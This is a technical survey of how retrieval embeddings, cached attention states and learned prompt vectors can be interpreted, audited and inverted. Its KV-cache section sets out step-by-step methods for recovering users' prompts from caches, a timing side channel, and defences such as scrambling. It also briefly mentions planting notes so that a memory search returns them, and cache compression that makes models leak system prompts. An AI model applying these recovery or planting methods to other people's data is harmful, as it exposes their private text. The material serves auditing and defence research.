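O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their main autoencoders had between 3,072 and 9,216 features, with 16 to 64 active at a time. One language model labelled each feature using the five abstracts that activated it most and some that didn't activate it. A second model used only the label to predict whether the feature would be active on six further abstracts, three of which did activate it. The median correlation between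 the second model's confidence and whether the feature was active was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. The inactive abstracts were random, so a label could do well on this test by getting only the general subject right.

They also used the features to change search results. For 50 queries in each field, they set one active feature of the query to zero and strengthened an unrelated one. Another language model compared the old and new results and tried to pick the altered features from five options. When the edited query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model was about 20% more accurate than when a language model had reworded the query to make the same change. This is evidence that the labels describe something that affects the search results, though they tested only the best-labelled features.

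In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) measured what an autoencoder loses when it reconstructs embeddings. They trained it on SimLM retriever embeddings of 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries, then searched with the reconstructed embeddings in place of the originals. In the table, an error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than always guessing the average embedding. MRR@10 is the average across queries of 1/rank for the first correct passage, counting zero if it isn't in the top ten. For the last column, a language model was given nine passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to pick out the one that didn't.

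| Active features | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 (originally 0.411) | Rank correlation with original results | Odd passage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.928 | 86% |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.936 | 83% |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.949 | 81% |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.959 | 76% |

More active features give a more faithful copy, but each feature becomes harder to interpret. The copy is also least accurate at the top of the ranking, which is the part a memory system relies on when it passes five items to the model. With 32 features, MRR@10 falls by a fifth, while the share of correct passages that appear in the top thousand falls only from 98.6% to 96.4%.

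Park and colleagues asked people to use the feature labels. Given a passage's labels, annotators picked the right passage from ten candidates 94% of the time, although the other nine were random and the topic alone would often have been enough. Given a query and two passages with their labels, they correctly predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher 90% to 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The annotators could also read the passages, and the results table doesn't include people who saw only the text, so it's hard to tell how much the labels helped.

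The most common features tended to be vague, so Park and colleagues reduced their weight in what the annotators saw. SimLM's own score makes no such adjustment, so these explanations might look tidy but leave out a vague feature that contributed much to the score.

Later methods are designed to tie the features more closely to the search. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) adds a second training objective so that the features preserve the relationship between queries and documents as well as the embeddings. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains one dictionary on embeddings of queries, documents, and texts that a language model wrote about each document. It then uses the labelled features to describe why a query and a document match.

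### A worked example

Suppose an encoder produces vectors of length one with three coordinates, and an autoencoder has found three features at right angles to each other, labelled "medicines", "allergies" and "travel". The store holds three notes. Someone asks, "Is penicillin safe for Ana?"

| Text | Embedding | Medicines | Allergies | Travel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.13, 0.73, 0.67) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | |
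| A: Ana takes a vitamin tablet every morning | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B: Lisbon trip: flights, hotel, museum, and Ana's rash after penicillin | (0.35, −0.09, 0.93) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C: The Lisbon hotel has no feather pillows, which suits Ana's allergy | (−0.13, −0.33, 0.93) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 |

If the system returns only one note, it returns A, and the model reads about vitamins. The raw coordinates don't explain why A scores highest. The third coordinate adds more to the scores of B and C than to A's.

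The features explain why Note A ranks above Note B. Note A scores 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.80 from medicines alone. Note B scores 0.80 × 0.48 = 0.38 from medicines and 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.22 from allergies, or 0.60 in total. Note B covers both subjects in the query's exact proportions, but most of its vector's length comes from travel, which the query doesn't mention. The operator can test this explanation by moving the rash into its own note. If the new note keeps the same balance of medicines and allergies, its features will be 0.80 and 0.60, and it will score 1.00 and rank first.

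Real features are messier. They aren't at right angles, so one feature in the query can add to or subtract from the score of a different feature in the note. The autoencoder also misses part of each embedding, and the missing parts contribute to the score:

q · d = q̂ · d̂ + (contribution of the missing parts)

An explanation of why A ranked above B is reliable only when the gap between their scores is larger than the difference in these contributions. The gap here is 0.20, but it could be far smaller between the fifth and sixth results in a large store. An auditor who has the original vectors can check by calculating the remainder.

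A developer can avoid the remainder by searching on the features themselves. Park and colleagues did this with a version of BM25, the classical keyword score. BM25 adds up a contribution from each word w in the query:

idf(w) · f (1 + k₁) / ( f + k₁ (1 − b + b · L / L̄) )

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, L̄ is the average length, and k₁ and b are constants. The factor idf(w) is large for rare words. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and the formula penalizes long passages. Park and colleagues replaced words with features and word counts with feature strengths. Their best version scored an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for ordinary BM25. For the question "when does the fall start", BM25 ranked a physics passage about falling objects above the right one, but the feature search found the right passage through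 features for solstices and October weather.

With such an index, the listed features account for the whole score, though their labels can still be wrong. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that vocabularies of this kind are easy to extract from existing retrievers.

### Causal studies, and the models they cover

Features describe the finished embedding. Researchers can use activation patching to find out how the model computes it. For example, they might add another mention of a query word to a passage, copy an internal vector from the model's run on the edited passage into its run on the original, and see whether the original's score rises.

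The best-known study of this kind, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), locates the parts of the BM25 formula inside a small ranking model based on MiniLM. Certain attention heads (units that each run their own attention calculation) compute a soft word count, which includes words of similar meaning and adjusts for repetition and passage length. Part of the model's table of word vectors encodes how rare each word is.

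This model, however, is a cross-encoder. It reads the query and one passage together and outputs a single score, so there is no passage vector to store. Systems use cross-encoders to rerank results after a bi-encoder has done the search. A finding about a cross-encoder can therefore explain why the second result moved to first place, but not why the search missed a note. The model is easy to confuse with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a bi-encoder that shares the MiniLM name and does produce embeddings.

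The mechanism varies even among cross-encoders. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) compared three of them in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, mainly by removing parts of the models and tracing how much each part contributed to the score. They found heads that match identical words in the early and middle layers and heads that match related meanings in the last ones, which fits the BM25 account fairly well. But MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that a passage was irrelevant, whereas the two larger models relied on signs that it was relevant.

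There is less causal evidence on bi-encoders. Vast and colleagues mention one causal study, in which Chen and colleagues examined how some attention heads handle repeated words in a retriever called TAS-B. Vast and colleagues avoided patching themselves because it is hard to scale across several models and datasets. Researchers therefore have labelled features for the encoders that write to vector stores, but have no account of the calculation as complete as the one for the MiniLM reranker.

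### Notes that a search tends to miss

An auditor can still learn how retrievers behave by testing them. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compares the scores a retriever gives different passages for the same question. It finds biases towards passages that are short, have the relevant material near the start, or repeat the question's wording. These biases can cause a passage without the evidence to rank above one that contains it. At least two of them work against a long session summary with the crucial warning in its last line. For the same reasons, a planted note would be more likely to surface if it were short and copied the expected question.

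*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers tend to miss particular entities, which it calls "blind spots", and that small probes can predict which ones. An operator could use such a probe to flag notes that need a second retrieval method, such as a keyword index.

Adding unrelated material to a store makes retrieval worse. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, merged a million web passages into a collection of scientific abstracts, and the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. They also analysed a toy model in which a query names one attribute and each document lists n attributes. The chance that a random irrelevant document outranks a relevant one is about exp(−c·d/n), where d is the embedding dimension and c is a constant. Longer documents are therefore easier to outrank, as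 note B was. An auditor should retest a store as it grows, for example from a thousand notes to a hundred thousand.

### How many combinations the vectors allow

Some tasks need several notes together, such as a drug, an allergy and a dose. Weller and colleagues proved that the embedding dimension limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose that every set of k documents out of n must be retrievable by some query, with each member scoring at least 2γ above every document outside the set. Then

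d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is short. Two different sets need query vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere of a given dimension. With a million documents, sets of ten and a score gap of 0.2, the bound is 52 dimensions.

The bound gives only the minimum number of dimensions. When Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly to return every pair from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound was 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that vectors with 768 dimensions could return every pair from about 1.7 million documents.

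The LIMIT dataset tests real encoders with 50,000 short profiles, such as "Jon likes apples", and 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes apples?". Each question has two correct profiles, and together the questions cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into the top hundred. BM25 was almost perfect, but on a small version with only those 46 people's profiles, it lost nearly 90% of its score when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read the 46 profiles directly.

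Later work mostly points to causes other than embeddings being too short. Archish S and colleagues note that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to separate a query's k right documents from the rest if the gap can be tiny, which is five dimensions for LIMIT. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the dimension needed for even the best possible gap grows only in proportion to k log(n/k), so squaring the number of documents, n, roughly doubles it.

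The larger figures from Weller and colleagues also need careful interpretation. For sets of 100 from a million documents, they give a minimum of 425 dimensions, again with a gap of 0.2. But *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large store the gap can't exceed about 1/√k, however many dimensions the embeddings have. For sets of 100 that limit is about 0.1, so no number of dimensions would allow a gap of 0.2, and the 425 figure is of little use in judging whether real embeddings are long enough.

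The most direct evidence comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the stored vectors fixed and calculated a query vector for each test question that would rank the right documents as high as possible. Across 20 datasets, these ideal queries found more than 95% of the right documents in nearly every case. Real query encoders rarely found more than 50%, even after further training. On one set of hard questions, a trained encoder found 98% of the right documents for questions it had seen and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that a better training method might narrow the gap.

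*The Voronoi Bottleneck* disagrees, attributing 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to too few dimensions. But it sorted the failures by hand, and the calculation by Wikum and colleagues is a better test of whether the stored vectors could have supported the right answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether training on similar data fixes encoders' failures on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues got at most 2.8% of the correct profiles into the top ten this way, and Archish S and colleagues got about 40%. The two groups used different models and training splits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Encoders that store one vector per token do much better. In Wikum and colleagues' experiments, one reached 99.8% on new LIMIT questions after training. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs retrieval tasks where a single vector per document would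 have to be exponentially large but several vectors of manageable size are enough.

A note that never comes up in an auditor's tests may still be reachable. With cosine similarity, every stored vector is its own nearest neighbour, so there is always some query vector that retrieves it. Whether an ordinary question produces a vector close enough depends on the query encoder, and replacing that encoder could bring up notes that never came up before.

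### Whether similar notes interfere

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, argue that memories with similar meanings corrupt each other. Their analysis concerns a memory that adds all its items into one matrix, M = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, where kᵢ is the key for item i and vᵢ its content. Looking up item j gives

M kⱼ = vⱼ (kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} vᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ)

The second term is unwanted content from every other item, and it grows as the keys become more alike. When the keys were very similar, recall collapsed with as few as five facts.

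A vector store keeps each item separately, so this equation doesn't apply to it. Adding a note about Lyon leaves the note about Paris intact, but either note can still take the other's place in the search results. Zahn and colleagues also measured this. When they stored 16,309 facts from Wikipedia as separate structured entries, embedding search found the right one 45.7% of the time, compared with almost never for a blended memory. When the entries were unstructured text, the figure was 4.1%. Looking facts up by an exact key made from the subject and the relation worked every time.

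## Cached attention states

Anyone who has the model's weights can read an unmodified KV cache more easily than an embedding. This is true even though the cache feeds its keys and values straight to the attention layers, while a vector store usually gives the model readable text.

### What the cache holds

For each token t, layer ℓ takes in a vector x(ℓ, t) and multiplies it by two fixed weight matrices:

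k(ℓ, t) = R(t) W_k x(ℓ, t)  and  v(ℓ, t) = W_v x(ℓ, t)

R(t) is a rotation that encodes the token's position. The layer uses each token's query only once, so there is no reason to save the query.

Keeping the keys and values avoids a lot of repeated work. To write 1,000 tokens without a cache, the model would process one token, then two, then three, for a total of about 500,000 token computations. With a cache it does 1,000. Each new token must still attend to all the earlier entries, and the cache grows by the same amount every time:

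bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, its cache of keys and values takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 13 GB. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The cache uses over a million bits per token, about 62,000 times as many.

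Other designs need less storage per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, several query heads already share each set of keys and values (grouped-query attention). DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, saves one compressed vector per token and layer, from which it can rebuild the keys and values. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) reports that this takes 31,104 bytes per token, compared with 327,680 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

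### How a cache becomes memory

The cache is working space during a single request and becomes external memory when a system saves it and loads it into a later request, as commercial services now routinely do. OpenAI's prompt caching reuses saved keys and values when a new request begins with exactly the same content as an earlier one. On OpenAI's recent models, the saved entries last at least 30 minutes, and developers can pay to keep them for at least 12 hours. At the usual rates, sending the same long opening ten times costs 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of ten times.

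DeepSeek's service writes a cache to disk for every request by default and usually clears it a few hours to a few days after its last use, according to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*. When announcing disk caching, DeepSeek (2024) credited the compressed design described above with making the caches small enough for cheap disks.

These services match only the beginning of a request because each entry depends on everything before it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CACHEPRUNE* that when the beginning is the same, the saved entries are identical to the ones the model would recompute. If a system moves a saved passage to a different place in a prompt, the passage's entries are slightly wrong, and the system has to recompute some of them to preserve quality.

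Some designs keep caches for much longer. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026), each agent's conversation is stored on disk as a 4-bit cache that can be reloaded. Kfir and Kfir propose that a personal assistant keep a cache of every past session, reload each one when the user asks a question, and combine the answers. They haven't built this, but they calculate that at 30,000 tokens a day, a year of caches from Llama-3.1-8B would take up 1.44 TB, compared with 49 MB for the text. Loading all the caches for one question would take nearly five minutes at 5 GB per second.

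Kfir and Kfir also list what must stay the same for a reloaded cache to be equivalent to a fresh run, including the weights, every earlier token (with any hidden instructions), the position numbering and the number format. Even then, real hardware introduces small numerical differences. A model update makes every saved cache invalid, so their design always keeps the text and treats the cache as a disposable copy.

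### Getting the prompt back

OpenAI's documentation correctly states that its prompt cache stores keys and values, "not the tokens themselves", but the tokens can be recovered from these. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao et al., 2025) tests three ways to do so, assuming an attacker who has both the cache and the weights of the model or a closely related one.

Algebraic inversion is the most direct way to recover a prompt from cached attention states. If the value projection W_v is square and invertible, x = W_v⁻¹ v recovers the layer's input x from the cached value v. In the first layer, x represents only the token, so this reveals the prompt. In deeper layers, x also contains information from other tokens and no longer corresponds to a word. Grouped-query attention also hinders inversion by making keys and values smaller than x. In Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 numbers but the key and value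 have only 1,024 each, so many different vectors x would give the same key and value.

Matching avoids the algebra. The attacker works through the text from left to right:

1. Take the part of the prompt recovered so far, and rank the possible next tokens by how likely the model thinks they are.
2. Run the model on the top 256 and compute the cache entry each would have produced.
3. Measure how far each entry is from the stored one. If a candidate is more than three standard deviations closer than the batch average, accept it and move to the next position.
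4. Otherwise, try the next 256.

This attack needs only one layer of the cache. It can go wrong when an incorrect token passes the threshold. On one passage, Luo and colleagues estimated a success rate of about 92% per token if the correct token is ranked 64th. After one mistake, the attacker is comparing against the wrong context. A better version first feeds known text to the model, measures how close correct matches are, and sets the threshold accordingly.

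The third method uses the model to read the cache. The attacker loads the whole cache, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and lets the model generate text.

Luo and colleagues ran all three on 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts shared words only when they come in the same order.

| Model that wrote the cache | Inversion, first layer | Inversion, middle layer | Matching, middle layer | Calibrated matching, middle layer | Repetition |
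|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.687 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.994 | 0.038 | 0.617 | 0.994 | 0.315 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.443 | 0.994 | 0.447 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.977 | 0.286 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled, using the base model's weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.227 | 0.122 | 0.421 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, using LLaMA-7B's weights | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

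With the right weights, calibrated matching recovers nearly everything. It was also fast, taking about five seconds per layer on average to search the full vocabulary on LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The last two rows matter for an investigator who doesn't have the exact model. LLaMA-2-7B is the same size as LLaMA-7B but has different weights, and no method worked across the two. On the fine-tuned model, matching worked well for the first layer (0.868 with calibration) but poorly for the middle one, although Luo and colleagues call it highly effective on that model. First-layer values are computed before any attention, so in models that encode position by rotation, each value depends only on its own token. An investigator could compute the first-layer values of all 128,000 tokens once and look up the stored values in that table. Fine-tuning evidently changes these values less than it changes the deeper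 layers.

Outsiders may learn something from a cache even if they can't see it. Wu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone sends a guess at another user's prompt and checks whether the reply starts unusually fast, a sign that the service reused a saved cache. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical on systems that match only whole blocks of 16 tokens, since the attacker would have to guess all 16 at once. Their objection is fair for free text but weaker for a standard form with one blank, where the attacker already knows the surrounding text. OpenAI lets developers separate customers' caches to prevent these attacks.

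### Scrambling the cache

To block all three methods, Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before it leaves protected memory. It treats the keys of a block of 16 or more tokens as the rows of a matrix K and stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M

S and M are secret invertible matrices. P shuffles the rows of each block in a new random order, and A is a secret mask with a few very large entries. The service can later use those entries to work out the row order, so it doesn't have to save P. It removes S, M and A before running attention, but can leave the rows shuffled because their order doesn't affect the output.

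On the scrambled caches, every attack scored about the same as a random string, while the models' accuracy on two standard benchmarks barely changed. The method added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 3,021 for ordinary AES encryption. Luo and colleagues measured both in unoptimised code, so AES could probably run faster. OpenAI says it may store its cached keys and values in encrypted form, so at least one large provider seems to find the overhead of encryption acceptable.

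Small blocks may not keep the cached states secret. Luo and colleagues estimate that the work of finding the secret matrices is proportional to (b²d + bd²) · b!, for blocks of b tokens and keys of d numbers. With b = 16 and d = 128, this is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a modern GPU cluster could plausibly carry out, but increasing b to 32 makes the computation infeasible.

The operator can reverse the scrambling exactly, but an investigator who seizes the disks without the secret matrices can recover nothing from the disks, so an inspection regime would have to cover the matrices too.

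### Whether two prompts can leave the same state

Matching would fail if two different prompts produced identical vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in an idealised model this essentially never happens. Write r(s; θ) for the top-layer hidden vector at the last token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

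s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

It assumes a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The transformer's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and take a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

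For any two prompts s and s′, the proof uses the function h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|² of the weights θ. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, which a random draw of the weights has probability zero of hitting. The first case is ruled out if h is nonzero for even one setting of the weights. For example, an attention head could attend to the first position where the prompts differ and copy the token there. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. A gradient descent step can distort the space of possible weights, but it can't map a region of positive volume into the zero-volume set where prompts collide.

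Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six models, comparing 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs, and found none.

They also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the hidden vectors at every position of one layer. Like the matching attack, it works from left to right and tests candidate tokens, but it uses gradients to choose which to test first. The number of tests is at most the prompt's length in tokens times the vocabulary size. On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tried, taking 28 seconds on average. Testing tokens in random order took over an hour.

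### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to real numbers with unlimited precision. At 16 bits per number, hidden vectors have a limited capacity, as embeddings do. A hidden vector from Llama-3.1-8B holds 65,536 bits, enough to distinguish all sequences of up to about 3,900 tokens. The model accepts much longer prompts, so some prompts must share a final vector, although such a pair is unlikely to turn up by accident. A cache does not have this fixed limit because it grows by a million bits with every token.

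A unique answer may also be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation. SipIt needs the hidden vectors at all positions. A KV cache covers all positions too, but it stores keys and values, which in Llama-3.1-8B together have half as many numbers as the hidden vector they came from. The theorem doesn't cover keys and values, but a similar proof would probably work, and the matching results suggest that they distinguish tokens well in practice.

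Real training also departs from the assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to Adam, a more common training method than plain gradient descent, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both widespread. Anyone can also deliberately build a model with collisions by giving two vocabulary tokens the same vector.

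Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing hidden vectors should have the same legal data-protection duties as one storing the prompts. For KV caches, this conclusion doesn't really depend on the theorem, because Luo and colleagues' recovery of the text is enough to support it.

### Rounding the numbers

Operators compress caches because they are large. Quantisation does this by storing each number in 8, 4 or 2 bits instead of 16. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) explains that keys are harder to round than values because a few of their coordinates are very large and dominate the error. The main cache in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses 4 bits per number.

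Let Δ be the smallest distance between the hidden vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. SipIt is guaranteed to recover the tokens from inexact vectors if the error in the stored vector is less than Δ/2 at every position. With larger errors, recovery is no longer guaranteed but may still succeed. An investigator who knows the rounding rule can round each candidate's entry in the same way before comparing. At 4 bits, the example cache still has 262,144 bits per token, which is more than enough capacity to distinguish tokens.

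The direct evidence on rounding is limited. Von Strauss rounded the hidden vectors of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The vectors of the hardest prompts to tell apart also got closer together as prompts grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt they tried from two models with 4-bit weights. This is a different test because rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, while rounding the cache discards part of the result.

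Luo and colleagues' experiments with random noise suggest that rounding is a poor way to hide a prompt. They added enough noise to LLaMA-7B's cache to reduce the model's score on a reading-comprehension test from 0.646 to zero. An attacker using calibrated matching could still recover the text, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.90 from the middle layer and 0.98 from the last.

### Dropping and merging entries

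Pruning, also called eviction, deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. One method, SnapKV, keeps the positions that the end of the prompt attends to most. It roughly matches normal accuracy on long-context benchmarks with about a quarter of the entries. *RestoreKV* (2026) finds that pruning does little harm at first but increasing harm as the memory budget shrinks.

Average scores can hide the loss of specific instructions when a KV cache is compressed. According to *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), some instructions in a prompt degrade faster than others, and the model silently ignores them. In the experiments, models leaked confidential system prompts. This makes the saved text less reliable for an auditor, because it still contains instructions that the pruned cache may have effectively lost.

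Pruning also breaks the chain that matching relies on. If one token's entry is gone from every layer and head, the attacker has to guess the token and test the guess on the next surviving entry. Three missing tokens in a row allow about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, though the attacker could use a language model to try the likely ones first. Matching is easier in practice because SnapKV prunes each attention head separately, so a token that one head drops may survive in another. Any surviving first-layer value also identifies its token without the rest of the chain. Luo and colleagues argue that asking the model to repeat the content still works after pruning, because what remains usually preserves the gist. The attacker then gets a paraphrase whose details may be wrong.

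*AnchorKV* (2026) compresses the cache without dropping tokens. It stores every token as a shared anchor plus a small correction, and at 20-fold compression it scores better than pruning methods do at 10-fold.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines the keys and values of every m tokens into one cache entry. The model also uses a stronger version that merges many more tokens per entry, and it keeps a small window of recent tokens unmerged. An attacker can no longer match the merged entries one token at a time. With groups of four and a vocabulary of 128,000, there would be about 3 × 10²⁰ possible groups.

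Checking a suspected text remains easy in all these cases, as it is with embeddings, because rounding, pruning and merging are normally deterministic. If a document run through the same system gives the same cache, it is very probably the source. Compression mainly hinders auditors who have no idea what the text was.

### What the model made of the prompt

An unmodified cache is a deterministic function of the text and the model's weights. Someone with the weights can therefore search for the text that reproduces the cache, and someone who also has the text can discard the cache and recompute it.

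An attention cache contains results of the model's computation that are not obvious from the prompt or the weights. Suppose a user asks whether a sleeping pill is safe before a night shift on the ward. The model may have inferred that the user is a nurse, and the deeper layers of the cache may carry that inference into every later answer. Someone who recovers the prompt can read the words "night shift on the ward", but needs a probe or another tool for examining activations to find out whether the model inferred a profession, and which one. The same tools would be needed while the model was running.

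The auditor can still learn something by replaying the session without the mention of the ward. If the answer changes, the mention affected it. These replays predict the model's behaviour only on questions the auditor thinks to ask.

Removing "on the ward" from the cache also requires editing the text. The operator has to cut the words and recompute every entry after them. Deleting only the entries for those words isn't enough, because the model computed the later entries after reading them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that the influence of discarded text persists in what remains.

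All of this requires the complete text, including any hidden instructions and any reasoning the model wrote that the service later discarded. An agent that receives another agent's cache may have none of this text. If someone has adjusted a cache by gradient descent, there may be no text that would produce it.

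## Soft prompts and learned compression tokens

Some stored vectors never had a source text. Instead of writing an instruction, a developer can create a soft prompt by adjusting the model's input vectors directly until the model behaves as intended. Related methods produce vectors that are used in place of a document, though they may not preserve its text.

### How a developer trains a soft prompt

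A transformer first looks up each input token in a table of word vectors. A soft prompt adds a few vectors that aren't in the table. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method for soft prompts.

1. Freeze the model's weights.
2. Place L extra vectors in front of the word vectors of every input. They can start as copies of ordinary word vectors.
3. Run the model on a training example and measure how wrong its output is.
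4. Take a step of gradient descent on the extra vectors instead of the weights.
5. Repeat with more examples.

In symbols, the method looks for

p* = argmin over p of E[ loss( M(p + x), y ) ]

Here M is the frozen model, x is an input and y is the correct output. E is the average over the training examples, and the plus sign means placing p in front of x. Training changes only p. Each word vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 81,920, about one for every 100,000 of the model's weights.

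The trained soft prompt is a kind of memory of the training examples, but the loss function rewards only correct outputs, so the examples need not be recoverable from the prompt. An auditor can usually recover, at most, a description of the task.

### Compressors and what their training rewards

Developers also want to replace a long document with a short sequence of vectors. *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes compressors that share one encoder across all documents from methods that optimise new vectors for each document. The well-known shared encoders differ mainly in their training objective.

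Gist tokens are a few special tokens that replace a prompt. The developer inserts them after the prompt and fine-tunes the model with an attention mask that hides the prompt from all tokens after the gist tokens. The model can then respond properly only if the gist tokens hold the information needed for the response.

AutoCompressors process a long text in segments. The developer trains the whole model to turn each segment into a few summary vectors, which the model reads along with the segments that follow. The loss measures how well the model predicts the later text, so the vectors can omit a name that never comes up again without increasing the loss.

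The in-context autoencoder uses two copies of the same model. One copy, with a small trained adapter, encodes the text as vectors, and the other stays frozen and rebuilds the text from those vectors. The system is also trained to continue the text, and is later fine-tuned on language tasks.

| Method | What training adjusts | What the loss rewards | Must the text be reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
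| Soft prompt | A few input vectors per task | Right outputs on the task | No |
| Gist tokens | The model | Good responses with the prompt hidden | No |
| AutoCompressors | The whole model | Predicting later text | No |
| In-context autoencoder | An adapter on the encoder | Rebuilding and continuing the text, then tasks | Yes, in the first stage |
| Cartridge, trained on the document itself | One cache per document | Predicting each next word of the document | Yes |
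| Cartridge, trained by self-study | One cache per document | Answering as if the document were in view | No |

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) collects published compression ratios. Gist tokens shorten prompts up to 26-fold with a minor loss in performance, and the in-context autoencoder shortens them about fourfold. A successor, 500xCompressor, reaches 480-fold, but quality falls substantially. Encoders typically reach only about tenfold compression when the text must be recovered without errors.

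### Cartridges

A Cartridge is a whole KV cache that a developer trains offline for one document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) first trained the cache to predict each next word of the document. The resulting cache took up 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache and let the model recite the document almost perfectly, but the model did badly on anything other than recitation. A cache that stores every word of a financial report may therefore be little help in answering questions about it.

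Their solution, called self-study, trains on conversations about the document.

1. Cut the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Show the model a chunk and have it write a question and an answer, using one of several generic prompts to vary the kind of question.
3. Start a cache of fixed length, filled with the real keys and values of the document's first tokens.
4. Run the frozen model on each conversation twice, once with the chunk in its context and once with the trainable cache instead.
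5. Adjust the keys and values so that the second run's predictions move towards the first's.

The loss for a cache Z is

Σ KL( P(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ P(next token | Z, conversation so far) )

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match.

Averaged over the benchmarks, these Cartridges matched the quality of the full document in context with 38.6 times less memory. The reduction was up to tenfold on medical records and up to a hundredfold on questions about research papers. Existing methods of compressing prompts and caches lost quality at twofold compression. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) also gives a range of 10 to 100 times for the memory reduction. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs to train one good Cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model.

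These ratios compare a Cartridge with the ordinary cache, but a Cartridge is also much larger than the text it encodes. A 2,048-position Cartridge for Llama-3.1-8B takes up 2,048 × 131,072 bytes, or 268 MB, while a 100,000-token document is less than half a megabyte of text. Discarding the text once the Cartridge is ready therefore saves almost no space.

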